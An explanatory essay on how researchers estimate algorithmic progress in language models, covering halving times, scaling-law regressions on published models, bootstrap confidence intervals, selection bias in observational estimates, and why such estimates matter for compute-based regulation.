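# Lag and revision in estimates of language-model algorithmic progress

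## What an estimate of algorithmic progress measures

In AI research, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Training a language model to predict text from a large body of examples takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, through better network designs, training procedures and data. The pace of this progress matters for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and for laws that use the number of training operations to determine which models to regulate.

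No instrument measures the pace of algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that growth in computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual in economics, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The remainder can therefore include things nobody would call an algorithm.

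### Compute, loss and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers often do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes two methods. The first counts the operations needed to run one example through the network, triples that number, and multiplies by the number of examples processed. The tripling accounts for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The second method multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction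 of that speed used. That fraction is often a guess, commonly 0.3.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next fragment of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that came next. If the model always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1 in 20, its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 20, meaning that the model does as well as someone choosing blindly among 20 equally likely options. Lower values of loss and perplexity indicate better performance.

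If an old training recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 25, the new recipe is 4× as efficient. A developer who switches to the new recipe but still uses 100 units gets the model that the old recipe would have produced with 400. Those 400 units are the developer's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year.

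That last step assumes that an advantage measured at 25 units still holds at 100, which may not be true. Anson Ho discusses the problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Ho takes an example from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26× as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An efficiency gain is therefore a gain at a particular scale, which a single number for the gain between two years leaves unstated.

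The definition also includes better data, which Ho suspects accounts for much of the progress, so Ho prefers the term "software progress". Estimates also depend on which training compute is counted, as distillation shows. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho's example in the Epoch AI newsletter is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirty times only because the count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

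Algorithmic progress is growth in how much developers get from each training operation, as distinct from growth in training compute, the number of operations they use. The two are easy to confuse because both are given as a multiple per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same 5× alongside an efficiency gain of 2× to 6× a year, a range that dates from 2024. Multiplied together, these rates would mean that effective compute grows 10× to 30× a year.

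### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers state the pace of algorithmic progress in two forms. The halving time, h, is the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The yearly efficiency factor is how many times less compute is needed after one year, so that 3× means a third as much. A year contains 12/h halvings, which gives the conversion:

yearly efficiency factor = 2^(12/h)

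*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with 14 months at the slow end of the range. Eight months means 1.5 halvings a year, which is an annual factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8×. Fourteen months gives 2^0.86, or about 1.8×. The halving time in months, h, is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor, so 3× a year corresponds to 7.6 months and 10× a year to 3.6 months.

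| Halving time (months) | Yearly efficiency factor | Factor after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3× | 147× |
| 8 | 2.8× | 23× |
| 9 | 2.5× | 16× |
| 14 | 1.8× | 5.9× |
| 16 | 1.7× | 4.8× |

A shorter halving time means faster progress, so the low end of a range in months becomes the high end of the range in yearly factors. A one-month change also has a larger effect when the halving time is short. Going from 14 months to 13 raises the yearly factor only from 1.8× to 1.9×, while going from 5 to 4 raises it from 5.3× to 8×. Percentages can also be misread. Erdil and Besiroglu correctly convert a 16-month halving time into efficiency growth of 68% a year, but the compute needed for a given result falls by about 40% a year, not 68%.

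### From retraining to regression

The first measurements of this kind for neural networks were of image classifiers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much training compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Using mostly open-source re-implementations, Hernandez and Brown trained well-known networks until each equalled AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and then counted the operations. The target was 79.1%, where an answer is correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The successive record holders needed 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and finally, in 2019, 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months.

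The results of even an experiment like this depend on details that seem minor. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that if its creators had stopped there, the headline figure would have been 30× instead of 44×. Changing the size of the training adjustments more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

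The same paper includes an early calculation of effective compute, which it describes as more speculative than the rest. The calculation estimates how much more compute the training methods of 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018, given more data but no new ideas. The compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold over those years. Multiplying that by the 25× efficiency gain the paper measured up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

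The method's weak point is the choice of target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later ideas seem to have added little. They might need almost any amount of compute to reach a hard one, and later ideas then seem to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess this time) and 0.67 months for a target of 88%.

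They instead collected published ImageNet results for more than a hundred classifiers, without retraining any, and fitted a regression to them. The data for each classifier were its accuracy, training compute, training set size and year of publication. In a regression like this, the researcher chooses the general shape of a formula, and a computer searches for the weights on compute, training set size and date that best reproduce the recorded accuracies. The result is an observational estimate, meaning that it rests on models other people trained and published and not on controlled experiments.

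The halving time is calculated from two of those weights. In the part of Erdil and Besiroglu's formula that stands for effective compute, the natural logarithm of training compute has a weight of 0.154 and each calendar year a weight of 0.159. Doubling the compute therefore adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Time adds the same amount in 0.107/0.159 years, or about 8 months. When they refitted the formula to many reshuffled versions of the data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, which is the "nine months" that people usually quote. They used a single weight for every year because they had too few classifiers to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant.

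A different hundred classifiers would have produced a somewhat different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how different. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated theirs with a common technique called the bootstrap. They drew classifiers at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new set was as large as the original, then refit and repeated the process. Their 95% interval ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from about 10× down to 1.4× per year.

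If researchers could repeat the procedure many times on fresh data, and if the formula were right, about 95% of their confidence intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 3.55 and 25.4 months. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings to be widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A credible interval, by contrast, does express someone's degree of belief. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year for all of training, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. This interval reflects considerations that no regression included, and Ho adds that it might change from one day to the next.

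### Rate and level

A halving time is a rate. The level of efficiency is something else: how many times less compute the recipes of a given date need than those of the reference year did. In Hernandez and Brown's work, 44× is a level, the one image classifiers had reached by 2019, and 16 months is a rate. They got the level by measuring it. Where nobody has a recent measurement, the only way to a level for today is to take an old one and carry it forward:

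level today = old level × (yearly efficiency factor)^(years since)

Suppose that three years ago the best recipes were 4× as efficient as those of the reference year. At 2.8× a year they would now be about 90× as efficient, and at 1.8× a year about 24×. The two estimates use the same old measurement and differ only in the assumed rate.

The effect becomes severe over longer periods. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate for language models to a gain of around 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. They call the extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. A gain of 22,000× in nine years requires a halving time of about 7.5 months. If the halving time were one month longer, a small difference in this field, the gain over the same period would be about 6,700×, less than a third as much.

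Levels also move unevenly. In Hernandez and Brown's series, the first step, from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, was a 4.3× gain, while the step from 21× to 25× was a gain of only about 1.2×. An average rate smooths this out, so a rate that is accurate over a decade can still give the wrong level for a particular month. The level also differs between laboratories, because some have better algorithms and data than others. Ho acknowledges this in the Epoch AI newsletter, criticising the assumption in one of Ho's own papers that all laboratories are equal at any given moment.

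Regulators need to know the current level of algorithmic efficiency. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission must amend that threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make it necessary (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). To decide when to amend it, the Commission needs to know what a developer can get out of 10^25 FLOP now, but outsiders have only already released models, from which they can compute a rate of progress over some past period. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a compute threshold has to come down once dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold, and it cites past rates from 3× to 60× a year.

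## How a rate is extracted from published models

Much of the later discussion of algorithmic progress starts from a preprint that Ho and colleagues released in March 2024. They estimated algorithmic progress in language models, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image classifiers. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning the model or prompting it to reason step by step.

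### From a scaling law to a halving time

The formula builds on a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of text it learned from. Ho and colleagues took theirs from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher has to estimate from data.

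This equation contains no dates. According to it, a network of a given size with a given amount of text would reach the same loss in 2013 as in 2023. To bring in progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that parameters and data both go further every year, each at its own steady exponential rate:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates. A network with 100 million parameters might perform in a later year as one with 110 million would have performed in the reference year, and 110 million is then its effective size. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with their effective versions gives the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted:

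L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

There are now two kinds of weight. α_param and β_data describe how fast the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, and α_year and β_year describe how fast it falls with the calendar. The growth rates are the ratios between them: α′ = α_year/α_param and β′ = β_year/β_data. The time in which effective data doubles, with the actual data unchanged, follows from setting D_eff equal to 2D, and the same step works for parameters:

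T_D = (β_data/β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param/α_year) × ln 2

The last step combines the two. Training compute is roughly 6ND, because each token costs about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and the backward pass triples that. Since compute is a product of N and D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, so the doubling times combine as reciprocals:

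1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the time in which effective compute doubles while actual compute stays the same. This is the halving time under another name.

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues found weights of α_param = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004 for parameters, and β_data = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036 for data. Effective parameters therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, each year and double in almost 12 years. Effective data grows by a factor of e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46, each year and doubles in about 9.2 months. Multiplying the two factors gives growth in effective compute of 2.6× a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months because they take the median over many resamples of the data.

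Almost all of the progress in this example comes through data, but that split is not robust. The 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero, so neither is statistically significant by itself. The total is significant because in resamples where one weight is high, the other is low. Ho later wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure would sometimes attribute most of the progress to parameters instead, while the total for compute seemed much more stable.

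### The models behind the estimate

To use a model in the fit, Ho and colleagues needed its perplexity on a common test, publication date, parameter count and training data size. They went through about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. This gave them more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, but only about 231 had all four.

Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, three standard collections of English text, served as the tests. The two WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share the same test set, but WikiText-103 has far more training text and a larger vocabulary. Ho and colleagues chose these collections because researchers had reported results on them for many years, which let them compare old networks with new ones. They left out models they expected to scale differently from the rest, including distilled and compressed models and models that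 retrieve information from a database.

Some papers describe a series of similar models. The paper on Meta's OPT models alone supplied 14. Models from one paper share most of their methods, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of models from different teams, and treating them as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Ho and colleagues therefore kept at most three models per paper, which removed another 35 to 50 (the preprint gives both numbers). As a check, they repeated the analysis with every model included and estimated that the errors of models from the same paper had a correlation of about 0.45. This analysis gave a halving time of 8.1 months.

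A less reassuring check concerned the definition of D. Developers often train a model on the same text several times. The preferred estimate counts only the size of the dataset, but D could also include every repeat. About 90 models had no record of how many times they were trained on their data. When Ho and colleagues counted repeats, the halving time was 3.5 months if they dropped those models and 9.1 months if they kept them and assumed a single pass. They call the results broadly consistent, and the intervals overlap, but the central estimates differ by a factor of 2.6.

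### Ninety specifications and one preferred result

The equation above leaves many choices open. Perhaps only data efficiency improves, or only parameter efficiency. The constants, exponents or rates of progress might differ between the three text collections, transformers might scale differently from older networks, and the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues tested 15 versions of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, for a total of 90 specifications.

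They compared the formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each formula, they removed one model from the data, fitted the formula to the others, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. A formula that merely fits quirks of the data will predict the missing models badly.

The version Ho and colleagues chose has separate values of A and B for each text collection but a single set of exponents and a single rate of progress. Its average squared error was 0.0486. Another version had a slightly lower error, 0.0485, but it needed two more weights and gave a different rate of progress for each collection. Ho and colleagues also set E to zero because their data could not determine it. Including E gave a halving time of 8.8 months.

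An average squared error of 0.0486 means that the formula typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22, or around 25% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%, so the formula's typical error on a single model is about twice the yearly effect it is supposed to measure. Versions of the formula with no algorithmic progress had squared errors of 0.063 to 0.067, so adding a trend over time reduced the squared error by roughly a quarter. This improvement is evidence of progress, although most of the differences between models come from their size and data.

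Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler specification, which fits the loss to compute and date and leaves out N and D. It failed badly, with a squared error of 0.72, about fifteen times that of the preferred version, and halving times of one to five months. A formula that contains only compute treats a network with one parameter and 10^24 tokens as equal to one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens. Nobody would train the first network, but the ratio of parameters to data in the collected models did vary by more than five orders of magnitude. The best fit gave compute almost no effect on the loss, so nearly all of the improvement was attributed to the date.

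With their preferred specification, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months from 100 bootstrap resamples. This is equivalent to 2.7× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Pooling the ten best specifications gave a similar central estimate and a wider interval. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS later that year has different numbers.

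### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Newer models are usually bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1× a year in the compute of notable models. If every developer followed that trend exactly, no regression could separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms.

The table illustrates the problem with six invented models. Their developers normally quadruple compute every year. The formula for loss is simpler than the real one. Loss falls by a fixed amount for each doubling of compute and by another fixed amount for each year. The last two columns give the losses that two rival explanations predict.

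| Model | Year | Training compute (A = 1) | Loss if only compute matters | Loss if algorithms also improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| B | 2020 | 4 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| C | 2021 | 16 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| D | 2022 | 64 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| E | 2022 | 1 | 3.60 | 3.30 |
| F | 2019 | 64 | 3.00 | 3.30 |

Models A to D can be explained in more than one way. One explanation is that only compute matters, and each doubling lowers the loss by 0.10. Another is that algorithms also improve, so that each doubling lowers the loss by 0.05 and each year lowers it by a further 0.10. A year of algorithmic progress is then worth two doublings of compute, which means a halving time of six months. Both explanations fit the four models perfectly, as do countless others, including some with a halving time of a few weeks. Adding more models on the same trend would not help to choose between them.

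Only E and F make it possible to separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements. E used as much compute as A but came out three years later, so any improvement on A must come from something other than compute. F used as much compute as D but came out three years earlier. The regression's estimate depends on models like these, which are unusually small or large for their year.

The answer then depends heavily on a few models and on how accurately someone measured them. Suppose that algorithms improve with a halving time of six months, that F does not exist, and that E's developers tested it in a slightly unusual way and reported a loss of 3.40 instead of 3.30, a difference of about 10% in perplexity. The fitted halving time would then be 12 months. If they had reported 3.20 instead, it would be three months.

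A longer gap between models makes such errors less harmful. If E had come out in 2020, only a year after A, its true loss would have been 3.50. The same error of 0.10 would have raised it to 3.60, equal to A's loss, and the fit would have found no algorithmic progress. With a gap of four years, the error would have changed the halving time only from six months to ten. Gains from better algorithms accumulate over time, while the error in a reported loss stays about the same size, so researchers need models that span many years to distinguish the gains from the error. They also need many models, so that the errors partly cancel.

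Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) derives the same dependence algebraically for a simplified version of Ho and colleagues' equation that contains only data and time. In that version, if dataset size varies little around its upward trend, even a weak link between dataset size and the quality of a developer's algorithms can greatly distort the estimated rate.

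Model E, for example, might be small because its developer had unusually good algorithms and did not need a bigger model to compete. Its low loss would then reflect one developer's skill, but the regression would count it as progress by the whole field. Large models can also bias the estimate, since the developers with the most data may also have the best methods. Whitfill points out that these two biases run in opposite directions and that it is hard to know which is larger.

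### Ways around the problem

Developers sometimes release several sizes of a model at once, which helps separate the effect of compute from that of time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. They measured performance by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half of the time.

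Their own data on OpenAI show why this approach is needed. Between 2018 and 2025, the company's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. From those trends alone, compute could account for all of the growth in the time horizon or much less of it.

Across 30 data points from the two families, a single slope for compute explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. Using this slope and a theoretical model of how research compute produces better algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, not far from the 2.7× in the preprint. They do not consider the slope test decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains from compute appeared to level off among the largest models. The estimate is also imprecise despite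 the cleaner measurement of compute's effect, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40× a year according to the Epoch AI newsletter.

A regression can also drop the assumption of a smooth trend over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* estimates a separate effect for each release period, so the weight on compute comes from comparing models released in the same period, when the general state of the field was roughly the same.

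Neither remedy deals with how efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from small experiments to estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360× over the LSTM from 2017 to 2023. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and data, which developers adopted after the Chinchilla paper, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

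Both gains grow with compute. If developers adopt the transformer once and then keep increasing their compute, its measured advantage over the LSTM rises every year even if nobody invents anything else. A regression on dates would show this as steady algorithmic progress. The argument depends on a long extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend up to 10^23, as Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter.

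Published models have so far given little sign that newer methods gain more from additional scale. Ho and colleagues tried a version of the formula in which all progress took this form, through changing exponents, and it predicted held-out models about as badly as the versions with no progress at all. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a similar test on newer models. The weight on compute was 0.642 for models released between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, and it was higher by 0.128 and 0.160 in two later periods. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the paper finds no evidence of a meaningful shift. But the increases are about a fifth and a quarter of the original weight, and they go in the direction that scale-dependent algorithms would produce, so the test gives little reason to rule out the effect.

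### The limits Ho and colleagues state

Ho and colleagues write in their preprint that the method gives no reliable information about progress over short periods or about the value of particular innovations, and they recommend experiments for the latter. They assumed a constant pace. They also compared the pace before and after various dates, but describe that test as statistically under-powered.

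They also had less data than they wanted. Few usable models date from before 2017, developers did not always test on the same texts, and many papers left out basic facts such as the number of parameters. The method breaks down quickly when data are scarce. In one check, they refitted the formula using only models that were not transformers, which roughly halved the dataset. The central estimate of the halving time hardly moved, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 months, which would mean that algorithms were getting worse, to 34.8 months.

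Differences in testing are another source of error. Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered one older network's perplexity by about 30%, with no change to its design. In another case, cleaning up odd formatting in WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10%, as much as a year of estimated progress. Ho and colleagues argue that ordinary changes in testing practice could not plausibly produce a 10% improvement every year. That seems right for gradual changes, but they acknowledge that the move to word fragments was probably a one-time change and may exaggerate the improvement around the time of the first GPT models.

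Longer context raises a similar question. Models can now use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation in the preprint, longer context could have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether this is a distortion or a part of algorithmic progress depends on what one wants to measure, and Ho and colleagues lean towards seeing it as an important part.

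The formula also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data, since both show up as growth in effective data. In addition, the Chinchilla scaling law describes dense transformers, which use every parameter to process every token, but more than half of the models in the dataset were not transformers. Ho and colleagues expect their main result to hold despite this mismatch because other types of network also follow scaling laws and many versions of the formula gave similar results.

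### Following one level of performance

Ho and colleagues also ran a check that needs no scaling law. Like Hernandez and Brown, they fixed a level of performance and plotted the compute that later published models used to reach it. The slope of the line gives the halving time. In the conference version of the paper, they report halving times of 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months for models that matched ALiBi, a later transformer. Both are longer than their main estimate but lie within its wide interval.

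They give two reasons for not relying on this method. The result depends on the chosen level of performance, and few later models both reach a given level and have known training compute. The first problem shows in the March preprint, where Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher, a large model from 2021. They used models with losses between 2.87 and 3.06 for Megatron-LM and between 2.79 and 2.93 for GPT-2. Although these ranges overlap, the halving time for Megatron-LM is about two and a half times that for GPT-2.

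Later attempts have had the same trouble. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses direct comparisons of this kind as a sanity check on its own statistical estimate and finds a very wide range of values, from 2× to 400× a year according to the Epoch AI newsletter.

The method is least reliable when the models are close together in time. Ho's extreme example in the newsletter is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times. More likely, the two companies had spent different amounts of compute on similar results, and drawing a line through two points a month apart turns that difference into a rate of progress.

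## What the confidence intervals cover and what they leave out

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate of the halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval covers only the uncertainty from which models happened to be in their sample. The calculation assumes that the formula is right and that nothing about the models is misleading. The most serious criticisms of the estimate concern those two assumptions, and a wider or narrower sample would not settle them.

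### Resampling the models

The interval comes from the bootstrap method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues refitted their formula to 100 random resamples of their own models. In each resample, some models appear two or three times and more than a third do not appear at all. The 8.4-month estimate is the median of the 100 results, and the interval is the range left after cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With only 100 resamples, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, so the ends are approximate.

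Of the six invented models in the previous section, only E and F made it possible to separate the effect of compute from that of time. Six random draws from the six models miss both E and F about 9% of the time, and a fit to such a set could give any halving time. The procedure can therefore detect when an estimate depends on a few unusual models, because the estimate varies more between resamples and the interval widens.

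A mistake in one developer's reported perplexity also widens the interval, because that model is in some resamples and missing from others. But if every developer's testing became slightly more favourable each year, every resample would contain the same drift. The halving times would agree closely, and the interval would not reflect the error.

The ordinary bootstrap also treats models from the same paper as independent evidence. When Ho and colleagues kept all the models and resampled them in clusters, the interval was 2.9 to 13.8 months, a little wider than the main one, mostly at the lower end.

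### Choosing a formula

All of those resamples use the same formula. To include some of the uncertainty about the formula itself, Ho and colleagues took the ten specifications that had predicted held-out models best and put all their bootstrap results into one pool. The median was 7.8 months and the 95% interval 1.5 to 17.6 months. As yearly factors, this is a range of 1.6× to 256×, compared with 1.8× to 6.3× for the preferred formula alone. (A later recalculation on updated data widened the published interval too.)

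The pooled interval includes a rate of 256× a year, which is hard to believe. It extends that far because some formulas that predict losses about as well as the preferred one sometimes give absurd rates of progress. This can happen because cross-validation tests only how well a formula predicts the loss. Most differences in loss come from the size of the model and its training data, so a formula can score well even if it models the effect of time badly.

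Ho and colleagues also varied the data and the calculation. The central estimates stayed fairly stable, but the ends of the intervals moved much more.

| Change to the method | Halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None (preferred estimate) | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Assume developers balance parameters and data optimally | 8.6 | 4.5 to 14.5 |
| Keep all models from each paper and allow for their correlation | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
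| Add a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Estimate the irreducible loss, E | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Count repeated passes through the data, drop models with no record | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Count repeated passes, assume one pass if there is no record | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Count repeats at a declining value, drop models with no record | 5.7 | 1.7 to 28.0 |
| Count repeats at a declining value, assume one pass if there is no record | 9.2 | 4.8 to 18.1 |
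| Pool the ten best specifications | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |

The two low central estimates, 3.5 and 5.7 months, come from the fits that dropped about 90 models. The table does not separate the effect of dropping those models from the effect of the new definition of training data.

Pooling ten specifications improves on relying on one, but the resulting interval reflects only the disagreements among those ten. All ten assume that progress depends only on the date and is the same for all developers. If that assumption is wrong, all ten estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

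### Why the intervals are lopsided

The preferred interval extends 3.9 months below the central estimate and 5.9 months above it. It is asymmetric because a halving time is a ratio with an uncertain denominator. For data, the doubling time of 9.2 months comes from dividing β_data (0.040) by β_year (0.036) and multiplying by ln 2. The doubling time would fall to 5.9 months if β_year were 0.020 higher, but rise to 20.8 months if β_year were 0.020 lower. It would be 83 months at a β_year of 0.004 and infinite at zero. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080, which extends just past zero.

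A negative weight gives a negative halving time, as in the interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months for the models that were not transformers. At its lower end, the compute needed for a given loss would double every 30.6 months, or rise by about 31% a year. The interval is easy to misread because no progress corresponds to an infinite halving time, which lies outside it, while a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, lies inside it. Extremely slow progress and extremely slow decline are nearly the same thing, but in months they are at opposite ends of the scale. In halvings per year, no progress would be zero and would sit between progress and decline. The sensible reading is that the smaller dataset was not enough to distinguish progress from no progress, and Ho and colleagues describe the result as not statistically significant.

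Converting a difference in loss into a difference in compute widens intervals in a similar way, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ho and colleagues estimated that using a transformer architecture lowers a model's loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. The upper end is 2.3 times the lower. At the scale of the largest models, the same effect is equivalent to a 7.2× reduction in compute, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. The upper end is then about 14 times the lower.

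### Developers choose their compute

The formula ignores differences in skill between developers. If these differences were unrelated to how much compute and data each developer used, they would only add noise, which the bootstrap would cover. But a developer can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, and Whitfill argues that this choice biases the estimate.

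To make the argument precise, Whitfill drops the irreducible loss and the term for parameters. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new last term contains ε, the amount by which one developer's use of data is better or worse than the average for its year. A regression on published models omits ε, so if ε tends to be high where D is high, the regression attributes some of the effect of the developer's skill to the dataset, which economists call omitted-variable bias.

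Whitfill derives the size of the resulting error in the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, for a very large sample:

bias = −(β_year/β + g) × c/(v + c)

Here g is the yearly growth of ln D along its trend, v is the variance of ln D around that trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. The bias has the opposite sign to c, provided that datasets grow over time, more data helps, algorithms improve, and v + c is not negative. The regression understates algorithmic progress if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, and overstates it if they use less data because they can outperform others without it.

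To see how large the error might be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The losses were artificial, with a known true rate of progress of 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found for data. Whitfill gave the simulated developers different levels of skill and varied the correlation between skill and dataset size, with 1,000 runs for each value. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% a year when it was −0.5.

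These percentages are continuous growth rates, so 45% a year is a factor of e^0.45, or 1.57×. The true doubling time for effective data was 18.5 months, but the regression found about 50 months in one case and 9 in the other. The 9 months are close to the 9.2 that Ho and colleagues got from the real models, so their result is compatible with progress at half the estimated speed. This does not establish 18.5 months as the true figure for real models, because Whitfill chose the spread of skill somewhat arbitrarily and warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously.

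Whitfill also suggests that the bias inflates the estimated rate of progress. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the amount of data are not subject to this kind of selection, and they give a β of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

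Ho repeats the factor of nine in the Epoch AI newsletter and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." But Whitfill presents the criticism as very much a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

One possible reason is the scale of the models. The estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, which agrees well with an older scaling law from 2020 but not with the Chinchilla law. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the two laws have similar slopes over much of this range. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a low exponent from a high one using their data.

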